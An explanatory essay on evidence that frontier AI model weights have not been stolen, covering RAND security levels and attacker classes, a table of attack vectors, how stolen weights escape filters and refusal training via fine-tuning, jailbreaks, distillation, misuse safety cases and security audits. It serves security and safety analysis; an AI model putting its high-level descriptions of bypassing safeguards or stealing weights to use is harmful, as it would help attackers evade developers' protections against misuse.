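# Evidence that a frontier developer's model weights have not been stolen

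## Model weights, the people who might steal them, and safety cases

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training starts with random values and adjusts them until the model gives useful answers, which takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run and alter the model. Three frontier developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, keep the weights of their leading models secret and sell access over the internet.

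Safeguards apply to a user who reaches a model in that way. The model has been trained to refuse dangerous requests, filters screen its inputs and outputs, and the developer can ban accounts. These measures have mattered more since 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to new models that year because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

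Someone with a stolen copy of the weights faces none of these safeguards. An argument that a model is safe because of its safeguards therefore also needs the premise that nobody outside the developer's control holds a copy (the no-theft premise). Evidence for this premise is hard to get, because copying the weights leaves the originals unchanged.

### What is in the file, and where the copies are

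*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND that supplied much of the vocabulary in this field, put the size of a frontier model in the terabytes. A trillion weights at two bytes each, for example, take up two terabytes. RAND considered this size an advantage for defenders, since a very large file is easier to watch than a small one.

The same file is valuable because it holds the result of expensive training. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and those sums leave out much of the work on data and design. A thief skips all of it and needs only the model's architecture (the arrangement of layers into which the weights fit) and computing power to run the model. The thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. RAND priced the computing power in 2024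 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

Model weights are always stored in more than one place. RAND considered five environments that need protection: the training cluster, the research systems where staff experiment on finished models, the servers for the company's internal use, the servers that answer the public, and the premises of any separate organisation that runs the model independently. Cloud companies own many of the data centres involved. Training software saves copies at intervals in case of a crash, operators keep backups, and a popular service loads the same weights onto many machines at once. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) added that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. RAND lists stray copies like these as a separate attack route, which works however well the main store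 is defended.

Developers also hold model variants that they don't release to the public. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, lists several: "helpful-only" versions without built-in safeguards, which staff use for testing; versions with extra training in dangerous subjects, which show how much harm the model could do at worst; and "model organisms", which researchers have deliberately taught to misbehave. A thief who took a helpful-only version would have no refusal training to remove. A no-theft premise that covers only the public version of a model therefore omits some of the developer's most dangerous files.

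Refusal training is not hard to remove. The developer adds it by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of examples, in this case dangerous requests paired with refusals. This changes the same weights that earlier training set, and they can still be changed afterwards. Anyone who has the file can fine-tune the model again on dangerous requests paired with compliant answers. Thiergart named this as one of the main harms of a theft, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning as relatively cheap and straightforward.

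A thief who steals a model's weights doesn't have to remove the developer's filters or bans, because the weights file doesn't contain them. Filters are separate programs that run beside the model on the developer's servers, and bans are entries in the developer's list of accounts. The stolen copy runs on the thief's machines, and the developer cannot recall it. In 2024, RAND knew of at least one leading model, arguably two, whose weights had leaked irreversibly.

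### Losses that are not theft of weights

Jailbreaking, the most familiar way around safeguards, means finding a prompt that gets the model to answer what it would normally refuse. The model still runs on the developer's machines, so the filters and logs still work, and the developer can close the account or retrain the model. Much the same is true when someone gains access to the service without permission. In April 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model on limited release. As described there, the group used the model without permission but did not take a copy of the weights.

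A spy might also go after know-how, such as training methods, designs and other techniques that make models better or cheaper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast this with weights, which are a single digital object that a company can lock up and which give a thief a working model at once. Know-how is scattered through code, documents and people's heads, and some of it can be passed on in a phone call. A thief who also has the chips, data and engineers can use it to build many future models. The no-theft premise would remain true even if a developer lost its best training recipe to a rival.

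In distillation, a company trains its own model on the answers of another company's model. It needs only access to the service, which it may obtain honestly or dishonestly. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. Distillation produces a new set of weights that imitates the original to some degree. RAND includes it in its list of ways to steal weights because RAND chose to cover mimicry as well as copying. The list also includes model extraction, in which the attacker chooses queries so that the answers reveal the model's actual weights. The no-theft premise is about copies, so a complete extraction would make it false, but distillation would not. A distilled model can still be dangerous, and a developer worried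 about that needs a separate argument.

### How an attacker could get in

RAND used published cases and interviews with 32 experts to compile 38 attack vectors, or techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights. RAND included a technique if it found a real attack that had used it, if several experts vouched for nonpublic cases, or if most of the experts who commented thought the technique was new but likely.

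| Category | Vectors | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a software flaw that the vendor does not yet know about (a "zero-day") |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | A deliberate backdoor in a security product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights |
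| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | A prompt that makes the server execute code |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Reading a machine's electromagnetic emissions |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | An armed break-in |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Tampering with equipment before delivery |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee, or getting a spy hired |

A real operation would chain several of these together. RAND stresses that strength in one row does not make up for weakness in another. Good software security, for example, is no help against a bribed engineer. Some of the tools are also cheaper than people expect. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of the connected device.

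### Who might try

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the resources available to a single operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions. The figures below are rough upper bounds.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks |
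| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

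OC3 puts two very different kinds of attacker together: criminal gangs and insiders, who may have no budget or team but do have a badge and a login. RAND grouped them because they cost about the same to defend against, even though the defences only partly overlap.

OC4 attackers have ten times the budget of OC3 attackers, and they also have legal cover at home and can intercept communications infrastructure. Experts estimated that eight of the 38 attack vectors were probably infeasible for the first three classes but feasible for OC4 or OC5. RAND's feasibility scores describe the chance that a single operation succeeds, but the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts were independent, 100 attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one success. No state would direct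 a whole year's effort at one company, but repeated attempts would still make theft more likely than the score for a single operation indicates.

The companies evidently take such attackers seriously. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that they are recruiting from the intelligence services. He quotes the chief executive of Strider, an intelligence firm, as saying that spies now target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries.

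### The five security levels

Each class of attacker has a matching security level. A system at SL1 can probably stop an OC1 operation, and so on up the scale, but the definitions become more cautious towards the top. A system at SL4 can probably stop *most* standard operations by leading state agencies. For SL5, RAND says only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of their top-priority operations.

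The levels are cumulative. At SL2, the company keeps the weights on servers and off personal devices, and logs sensitive interactions, but the level does not address insiders. SL3 does, by giving fewer people access and requiring them to use software that makes copying difficult. It also requires two independent layers of security between an attacker and the weights. SL4 requires four layers, as well as hardware that limits the rate of outgoing data, because at this level RAND no longer trusts software alone at the critical points. SL5 requires eight layers and, outside production use, keeps the weights on a network with no connection to the outside world.

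RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also finds that current best practice at frontier developers falls short of it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* suggests that SL5 would require purpose-built facilities with components that let data flow in only one direction. The tradeoff would be limited connectivity and fixed software.

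The scale rests on expert judgement. RAND's interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND declined to present the levels as a complete standard. The levels also describe how a system would fare if attacked, not whether it has already been attacked. A developer could reach SL3 this year even if someone stole a copy of its weights last year.

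### Where outsiders place the leading developers

The most recent estimate comes from a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026. Three articles retell that report and should count as one source. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, attributes the estimate to two people familiar with the matter, who put OpenAI and Anthropic "at or just below" level 3. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) uses the same wording, but Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both below level 3.

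Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, took the harsher view on the record that neither is fully at SL3. According to Faisal, Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The objection has some merit, because an outsider cannot see most of what separates one level from the next and could err in either direction. But the dispute is narrower than it appears, because Anthropic had itself written in August that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or states with novel exploits.

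*Closing the AI Security Gap* gives a slightly more favorable assessment, placing frontier companies broadly at SL3. It credits Anthropic with one or two measures at or near SL4, such as blocking any program that isn't on an approved list. In May 2025, Thiergart had guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some well behind. An undated forum post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, gives a guess of slightly above SL2 for OpenAI and describes Google DeepMind's claim to SL2 as credible.

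The estimates differ by about one level, and none of them places a whole company at SL4. If they are roughly right, the leading developers can expect to stop most lone hackers and perhaps a criminal syndicate. The security level gives little reason to assume that the weights are safe from a foreign intelligence agency that spends a year trying to steal them, so the no-theft premise would need other support in that case.

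### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways, and AI developers have borrowed the idea. The argument is made up of claims, each supported by evidence or by smaller claims. A critic looks for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a step in the argument.

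Suppose a developer claims that no employee's laptop holds a copy of the weights. Its evidence is that the security team searched all 2,000 company laptops on 1 March for files that match the weights and found none. A critic points out that forty of the laptops were switched off that day. This is a defeater, but the team can easily deal with it by scanning those forty.

The critic then points out that the scan would not recognise the file if an employee had encrypted it or cut it into small pieces. The claim may still be true, but the scan is now much weaker support for it, and repeating the scan would not help. The team needs another kind of evidence, such as network records showing that no laptop ever received that much data from the servers that store the weights. If someone finds a copy on a laptop, the claim is false, whatever other evidence the team has. Even a perfect scan on 1 March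 cannot detect a copy made on 2 March.

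## Where a misuse safety case assumes that no theft has happened

A full misuse safety case has many more parts than the claim about the laptops. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer whose tests have shown that its model would help people cause large-scale harm if it answered every request. The developer therefore has to argue that its safeguards work, because it can't argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous.

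### The example, claim by claim

The top claim, C0, is that the AI assistant with its safeguards does not pose risk above a threshold T, which is an expected amount of harm, such as a number of deaths per year. Three claims support C0.

| Claim | What the developer asserts | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | The assistant can push risk above T in only one way: by helping novices along one particular route to harm | Experts' reading of dangerous-capability tests |
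| C2 | As long as the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its policies, risk from that route stays below T | Red-team results, a quantitative risk model, expert judgement |
| C3 | The safeguards will stay in place, or improve, for the whole deployment | The developer's policies, and one sentence about outsiders |

A novice is someone with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The safeguards are refusal training, identity checks, filters on inputs and outputs, bans, reports to the police, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and daily retraining against newly discovered jailbreaks.

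Most of the effort goes into C2. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and a red team of hired specialists and bounty hunters tries to get the model to answer them. The developer records how long each tester spends and how many answers they get. When a tester would have been banned, the developer tells them but lets them continue, and adds the time that a separate team needed to get around the identity checks. The developer then combines the testers' results into an estimate, E(r), of how long a novice would have to spend evading safeguards to get r answers.

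A risk model turns this estimate into expected harm:

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *f_T(t)* describes how much time novices are willing to put in, and *p(t)* is the chance of success after time *t*. The safeguards enter the model in one place only:

$$p_{\text{post}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

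*Q* is the number of requests a novice makes per day, "pre" means the assistant without safeguards, and "post" means the assistant with them. Suppose a novice needs 200 answers and makes ten requests a day, which takes 20 days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards for 200 requests adds 100 days, the novice needs 120 days to reach the same chance of success, and many will have given up by then.

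A novice with a stolen copy spends no time evading safeguards, so E(r) drops to zero, the 120 days become 20 again, and the red team's measurements no longer apply to that novice. Getting the copy and setting it up takes some effort, but only once, however many requests the novice makes.

Only C3 could rule this out. Clymer and colleagues give two items of evidence for it. The first is the developer's policies of testing before release, continuing to test afterwards, and correcting problems within a month. The second is a judgement that no outside actor "seems likely to be motivated and capable of removing safeguards". They name no actors and cite no evidence about security. However, they set out to cover safeguards on a service that the developer hosts, and they present their argument as one of several possible routes.

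Still, the safety case relies on that one sentence alone to rule out theft, and its wording fits theft badly. If someone copies the weights, the safeguards on the deployed assistant stay in place, so C3 remains literally true while an unprotected copy runs elsewhere. C0 may also remain literally true, if "the AI assistant" means only the developer's own service. To assess whether the *model* is dangerous, a reader has to count theft as "removing safeguards" and then ask for much better evidence.

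The developer's policies are also weaker evidence than they look. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of a 186-page document, reports that something like C3 was false for nearly a year. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran all traffic from its human-feedback vendors without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. About 50,000 people, vetted only by the vendors, had about 133 million exchanges with the models. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped Anthropic from recording what they would have flagged.

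Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. But in the middle of this period it had published the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), which rated the risk from known biological and chemical weapons "very low but not negligible", a rating it revised in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* remarks that safety reports seldom correct earlier ones. No attack had occurred, and Anthropic had sincerely believed that its safeguards were in place.

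### Three premises in one

The assumption that no theft has happened consists of three premises, because a safety case has to hold on the day someone relies on it and for some time afterwards.

The *past premise* is that nobody has taken a copy so far. It covers the whole period since the developer first saved a copy capable enough to be dangerous, and it applies to every storage location and every variant, including the helpful-only ones. The evidence has to be historical: an inventory of where copies have been, records of who opened them and how much data left each network, and the results of investigations into anything suspicious. The records have to cover the whole period, because a developer that began logging transfers in March cannot use those logs to rule out a theft in February. The developer also has to keep its network records so that it can search them later, just as Anthropic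 could look for misuse during its filter gap only because it still had the transcripts.

The *future premise* is that nobody will take a copy while the safety case is in force. The evidence for it is the strength of the defences against particular classes of adversary, and an estimate of how those adversaries will improve. C3 covers "the duration of the deployment", which is too short because a developer may keep the weights after it withdraws the model, and they would be just as dangerous if stolen then.

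Anthropic expects the future premise to become harder to defend, and ai.rud.is lists three reasons from the August report. First, the company keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies. Second, models improve faster than defences do. Third, the weights become more attractive to steal as developers close the other ways of getting unrestricted answers, through stricter identity checks and defences against distillation. The third reason is awkward for the whole approach, because a developer that does better on C2 gives others more reason to steal its weights, which would make the future premise false.

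The *detection premise* is that staff would notice a theft in time to act. Evidence for it could come from exercises in which an authorised team copies a decoy file and sees whether anyone notices, and from how long real intruders have gone undiscovered in the past. "In time" also needs a definition. If harm could follow three months after a theft and a useful response takes one month to organise, staff have two months to notice, counted from the day of the theft, which the developer doesn't know.

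Excellent new controls support the premise that the weights will not be stolen, but not the premise that they have not been stolen already. Staff having noticed no theft is good evidence for the second premise if they would almost certainly have noticed one, but very weak evidence if they would have noticed only one theft in ten.

### Why a month is enough for a jailbreak but not for a theft

Clymer and colleagues give the developer in their example one month to correct a failing safeguard. They check this allowance with a simulation in which novices begin attempts at misuse at random times, and then a jailbreak appears that completely defeats the safeguards. Because attempts take time, risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so one month is short enough. They describe the figure as arbitrary and accept that it would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within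 days. If no repair works, the developer can restrict access to the assistant.

That last resort makes the month defensible, but it works only if the model runs on the developer's machines. A jailbreaker has to query those machines for every answer. Anthropic expects a non-expert who wants to make a biological weapon to need dozens of queries over weeks if not months, so fixing the jailbreak partway through would leave that person without the remaining answers. Someone who holds a copy of the model can keep getting answers even if the developer shuts down the whole service.

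In April 2026, for example, contractors at data-labelling companies used Mythos Preview without authorisation after exploiting a flaw to get an API key, a password that lets a program use the service. The Next Web reports that the route stayed open for several weeks, that Mythos Preview was accessible for about two of them, and that Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip. It then contained the problem within 90 minutes. That ended the matter because nobody had taken any weights. If the contractors had been copying the weights, an equally quick response would have stopped further copying but left them with the copy they already had.

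Noticing a theft lets the developer respond to the harm, but not undo the loss. In the risk model, a theft removes E(r), the term that safeguards were supposed to increase. The remaining terms are the number of attempts, their chance of success and the damage each success does. Governments, hospitals, laboratories and network operators have most of the control over these. Clymer and colleagues mention measures such groups could take, but leave them outside their safety case. A developer that learns of a theft early can warn these groups early. In a separate framework, Anthropic counts the unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident in its own right, so staff who know of a theft would not have to wait for harm before treating it as an emergency.

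Theft is less harmful than this comparison suggests, for two reasons. First, every novice in the simulation can use the jailbreak as soon as it appears, whereas a stolen copy begins with one holder and may never spread. Second, the added danger fades over time, because once equally capable models are free to download, a stolen copy gives its holder little that others lack. According to a personal opinion on ai.rud.is, the open model GLM 5.3 is already as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5. If so, the theft of Mythos 5 would do much less harm than its price suggests, but the developer would have to explain what its safeguards were still achieving.

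### How two developers handle the premise

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), treats theft as part of the misuse problem. It divides countermeasures into deployment mitigations, which make a hosted model harder to misuse, and security mitigations, which make its weights harder to steal. The researchers say a developer needs both because a thief can often remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. They list stolen weights, harmful requests to the hosted model and abuse of a fine-tuning service among the routes that a red team should test.

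Under their approach, an *inability* case can do without the no-theft premise. In such a case, the developer argues that the model lacks the dangerous capability altogether. Theft then matters much less, provided that the tests gave the model the same help a thief would give it. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend testing models without mitigations that suppress their capabilities. Anthropic similarly thinks its weaker models would add little catastrophic risk even if attackers had full access to them. The premise becomes necessary when a developer argues that safeguards, rather than a lack of capability, prevent misuse.

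Shah and colleagues describe a good division of labour, which bears mainly on the future premise. Least-privilege access and hardened servers make a theft less likely, and a red team that tries to steal the weights can find out whether a thief could get in now. Neither can establish that no one has already stolen them, so a developer that adopted the whole programme would still have to argue the past premise separately.

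Anthropic's February 2026 report states the premise much more openly than the example safety case does. It lists eight ways in which someone might get sustained help with a known biological or chemical weapon. One is that the person steals the weights. Another is that someone else steals them, removes the safeguards and distributes the model widely enough for the person to use it. Anthropic considers both unlikely. It believes that most attackers would find the theft very challenging, and that a thief who distributed the model would have to do so without Anthropic discovering and stopping it.

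The same report sets the standard that a frontier developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe, whether through its products or "via theft of model weights". Anthropic concludes that it meets this standard. This improves on a single sentence about motivated and capable outsiders, because a critic can now see what the company claims and ask for the evidence.

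Anthropic's evidence is a description of its security programme, which lists ten controls and the attackers they are meant to stop. Anthropic aims to protect its stronger models against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excludes state programmes that target the company specifically, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have persistent access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. In August, it still excluded states and sophisticated insiders.

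All of this supports the future premise, but only against some attackers. The point about shutting down distribution belongs to the detection premise, and it is doubtful because a developer may be able to get a public website closed but is much less likely to reach everyone who downloaded the file while the site was up.

Anthropic says that a developer would probably need security roughly in line with SL4 for a model that could significantly help well-resourced teams make novel weapons worse than any known pathogen. No outside estimate puts a leading company at that level. Anthropic avoided this problem in February with an inability argument, judging that Claude Opus 4.6 lacked the capability and rating the risk low "but with substantial uncertainty". If a later model has the capability, Anthropic will need the premise that its weights have not been stolen even by attackers it currently excludes.

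### Whether limiting the case to novices removes the problem

A defender of the example safety case can reply that none of this matters, because the case is about novices, and people with less than $30,000 do not break into frontier AI companies. The leading developers can expect to stop most lone hackers, so theft by novices is a remote possibility that the safety case can leave out.

The reply is mostly right about who could carry out the theft, but the definition of a novice includes more people than it seems to, because it refers to experience in the field where the harm would occur. In a bioweapons safety case, an engineer at the developer who knows no biology and has $20,000 in savings is a novice, and that engineer may have access to the weights. A talented hacker who knows little chemistry is also a novice.

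The larger problem is that a novice could use a copy that someone else stole. Clymer and colleagues already let their red team buy jailbreaks on the dark web with the resources a novice would have, because novices can buy what they can't make. A criminal group could sell a stolen model, or rent out access to it, in the same way. An activist or angry employee could publish the file, making it free to obtain. A state could pass it to a group it sponsors. The novice could also afford to run the model. At RAND's 2024 price of half a cent per thousand tokens, $30,000 pays for about six billion tokens.

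Anthropic's list covers part of this. It includes the person who steals the weights directly and the thief who makes the model widely available. It includes neither a private sale to one buyer nor a gift from a state to one group, unless the item that Anthropic redacted covers them.

The best answer to the objection is that the attackers most able to steal weights are states, and a state may well keep its copy to itself. It gains most from the model while its rivals lack it. Spreading the copy would reveal the theft, and a pandemic that a novice started with the model's help could reach the state's own population. In a statement on open-weight models, Anthropic suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry. A state that stole a model instead of training one could have the same reasons for not sharing it. Clymer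 and colleagues make a similar argument about data poisoning, which means tampering with a model through its training data. They dismiss the threat on the grounds that nobody who might do it would plausibly want to help novices make pathogens.

The strongest form of this defence is that few attackers are both able to steal the weights and willing to share them. States can steal the weights but would keep them, and the criminals and activists who would spread them mostly can't get them. If that is true, "motivated and capable" is a better phrase than it first appears, because it describes few attackers.

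It is a reasonable argument for lowering the estimate of risk, probably considerably, but not to zero. A state that keeps a copy gives others another place to steal it from, and the developer can neither inspect nor improve that state's security. States also change their minds, particularly in wartime. Insiders are an exception to the argument, because an employee with persistent access can reach the weights without a state's budget and might publish them out of anger, principle or a need for money. Anthropic excludes such employees from the threats its protection is meant to cover.

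A state that steals the weights and keeps them to itself can also undermine C1, the claim that the assistant adds serious risk only by helping novices. The experts who judge C1 must consider what a trained weapons team could do with an unrestricted model, unlimited time and any fine-tuning it wanted. If such a team would gain much from the model, C1 is false even if the state never shares its copy.

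A safety case limited to novices replaces the premise that no theft has happened with the weaker premise that no stolen copy has reached novices or will reach them. The weaker premise is more likely to be true but harder to check, because the evidence lies with the thief and the thief's customers, outside any system the developer controls. Checking it would require someone to watch the places where stolen models might appear. Anthropic pays specialist firms to search the deep and dark web for jailbreaks, markets in jailbreaks and leaked API keys. It has published only part of the list of what these firms search for, and that part does not include copies of its weights.

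## What security audits can show

In a security audit, an outsider compares what a company does with a written standard. Banks and cloud companies already pay for these audits, so an audit is the most familiar evidence a developer could offer that its weights have not been stolen. The audit's value depends first on the standard, and developers have mostly written their own standards for protecting model weights.

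### What the developers promise

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve policies, eleven of which include measures to secure model weights. The three leading developers differ widely in how clearly they name the attackers their policies guard against. The entries for OpenAI and Google DeepMind come from the policies in force in December 2025.

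| Developer | Promise | Attackers covered | Attackers left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | To be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal weights | Hacktivists, criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees, untargeted state programmes | States that target the company, about ten groups with state-level resources, sophisticated insiders |
| OpenAI | "Appropriate security controls" for models with High capability | None named | None named |
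| Google DeepMind | A recommended RAND level for each dangerous capability, from SL2 to SL4 | Those of the RAND level | At SL4, the top-priority operations of leading states |

Anthropic's list comes from the ASL-3 Security Standard in the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (ASL-3 is the company's own label, separate from RAND's SL3). Anthropic left out states and state-level groups because it expected tests to confirm that the model would not make them much more dangerous. That is a fair reason to ignore what such a group would do with the model itself, but not what it might pass on to others.

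Anthropic has since replaced that version of the policy, but its August 2026 risk report kept the main exclusions. The third version requires a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap for security and other protections. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, objects that Anthropic now promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself whether the argument is good.

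OpenAI's policy lists security themes for an auditor to check but doesn't specify what kind of attacker the defenses should withstand. OpenAI does promise to publish summaries of findings from internal and independent audits. Google DeepMind's security levels are easier to interpret because RAND has defined them, and Google DeepMind reserves SL4 for models that could automate most AI research. But the company calls these levels recommendations for the whole industry, and its own adoption may depend on what other companies do.

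### Whether Anthropic met its own standard

Anthropic's standard is the most specific of the three, so an outsider could accuse the company of breaking it. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, noted that the standard requires protection against corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude, Anthropic's model, from their own data centres, so their machines hold copies of the weights. If a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, the company's espionage team would have almost unlimited physical access to those machines. Habryka argued that a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty, and concluded that Anthropic was probably in breach.

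Habryka did not consider the arrangement especially reckless. He put the chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of the theft at about 50 per cent, and the chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6 per cent.

Two Anthropic employees replied. Jason Clinton, the deputy head of information security, wrote that the company applies its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deploys models, including the cloud, but that he could not discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky answered that the standard did not cover this threat, because someone at a cloud company with access to the weights counts as an insider. He also doubted that these companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners, and said he was mainly concerned about individuals and small terrorist groups at the current level of capability.

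The exclusion that Karnofsky relied on was new. According to Anthropic's version history, the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" until 14 May 2025, when an amended footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders. That month the company released Claude Opus 4, which *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes as its first deployment under ASL-3. An auditor that summer would have applied a less demanding standard than the one Anthropic had published in March.

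The two sides also disagreed about how many people the footnote excludes. Habryka said that he and others had assumed 50 to 100, but he estimated 2,000 to 3,000 on Karnofsky's reading. Karnofsky replied that he did not think thousands of people at partner companies had *authorised* access to the weights. He later added that the standard does cover attacks by workers who have physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights. His impression was that Anthropic is highly protected against such workers, though he did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls.

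That makes much of the dispute a factual one about whether someone who can reach the machine, but isn't authorised to read the weights, can still extract them. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that no employee, however senior, can read a customer's data. The security consultancy NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gap that would undermine Amazon's claim. Habryka answered that researchers have a long record of breaking such hardware once they have physical access to it, and that Anthropic itself had published a paper on protections that most data centres still lack.

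Habryka has the better case on the wording. The policy lists "internal employees" among the attackers, and few readers would guess that "insider" includes an executive at Amazon. Karnofsky was not persuaded but still promised to push for clearer text. Neither side offered evidence about Anthropic's actual deployments that an outsider could check. An auditor could settle that question, given access to the partners' data centres as well as Anthropic's.

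### How an audit works

When a developer hires a firm to audit the security of its weights, the developer first describes in writing the systems that hold the weights. The two sides then agree on the *scope* of the audit, which is the set of systems, offices and dates it will cover. The auditor doesn't test anything outside the scope.

The next item is the list of *controls*, the specific safeguards that the developer claims to operate. Each must be concrete enough to test. For example, an auditor can test "a manager approves each request for access, and the access expires after 24 hours", but "we restrict access to the weights" is too vague.

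The auditor then asks for a complete list of the occasions when the control should have operated. If staff received access to the weights 240 times during the year, the auditor might choose 25 of those grants and ask to see the request, the approval and the record of expiry for each. This is *sampling*. It works well for finding controls that fail often, but badly for finding one that failed once. If one grant in twenty lacked an approval, a sample of 25 would miss the problem about 28 per cent of the time:

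$$0.95^{25} \approx 0.28$$

If only one of the 240 grants was improper, the sample would miss it about 90 per cent of the time. An accountant can usually accept that risk, because one bad invoice seldom matters to a large company's accounts, but a thief may need only one improper grant to steal the weights.

In *interviews*, the auditor asks engineers how they get access to the weights in practice, watches them do it, and compares this with the written procedure. Staff may mention shortcuts that aren't documented.

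Finally, the auditor writes an *opinion*. A clean (or "unqualified") opinion means the description was fair and the controls met the criteria in all important respects. In a qualified opinion, the auditor names the exceptions. Either way, the auditor offers reasonable assurance rather than certainty, and relies partly on the developer's managers' written statement that they have disclosed what they know.

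### SOC 2 and ISO 27001

SOC 2 is one of the two kinds of audit that business customers usually ask for. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants designed it, and an independent accounting firm has to issue the report. In a Type I report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether suitable controls existed on a single date. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked throughout a period, usually three to twelve months. A developer that installed an approval system on 30 June could get a clean Type I report dated 1 July, even if anyone in the building could have copied the weights in May.

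ISO 27001 is an international standard for how a company manages security. To be certified, a company must assess its risks, choose controls to deal with them, and check its own work. An auditor from a certification body reads the company's documents, then visits to see whether staff follow them. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter visit every year.

| | What the auditor examines | Time covered | What it leaves out |
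|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | Whether the description is fair and the controls are suitable | One date | Whether the controls worked before or after that date |
| SOC 2 Type II | The same, plus tests of whether the controls worked | Usually three to twelve months | Earlier periods, systems outside the description, single failures that sampling misses |
| ISO 27001 | Whether the company has a working system for managing security risks | Visits over a three-year cycle | Continuous proof that each control worked, and anything outside the scope on the certificate |

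Neither audit requires the company to withstand a particular class of attacker, so two developers could hold the same certificates even if one could stop only lone hackers and the other could stop many state-sponsored groups. The company also chooses much of what the auditor sees. Under ISO 27001, it lists which of 93 reference controls apply to it and must explain any it leaves out. Under SOC 2, it can "carve out" a supplier, leaving the supplier's controls to a separate audit. A developer that rents its servers could therefore carve out the data centres that Habryka's complaint is mainly about.

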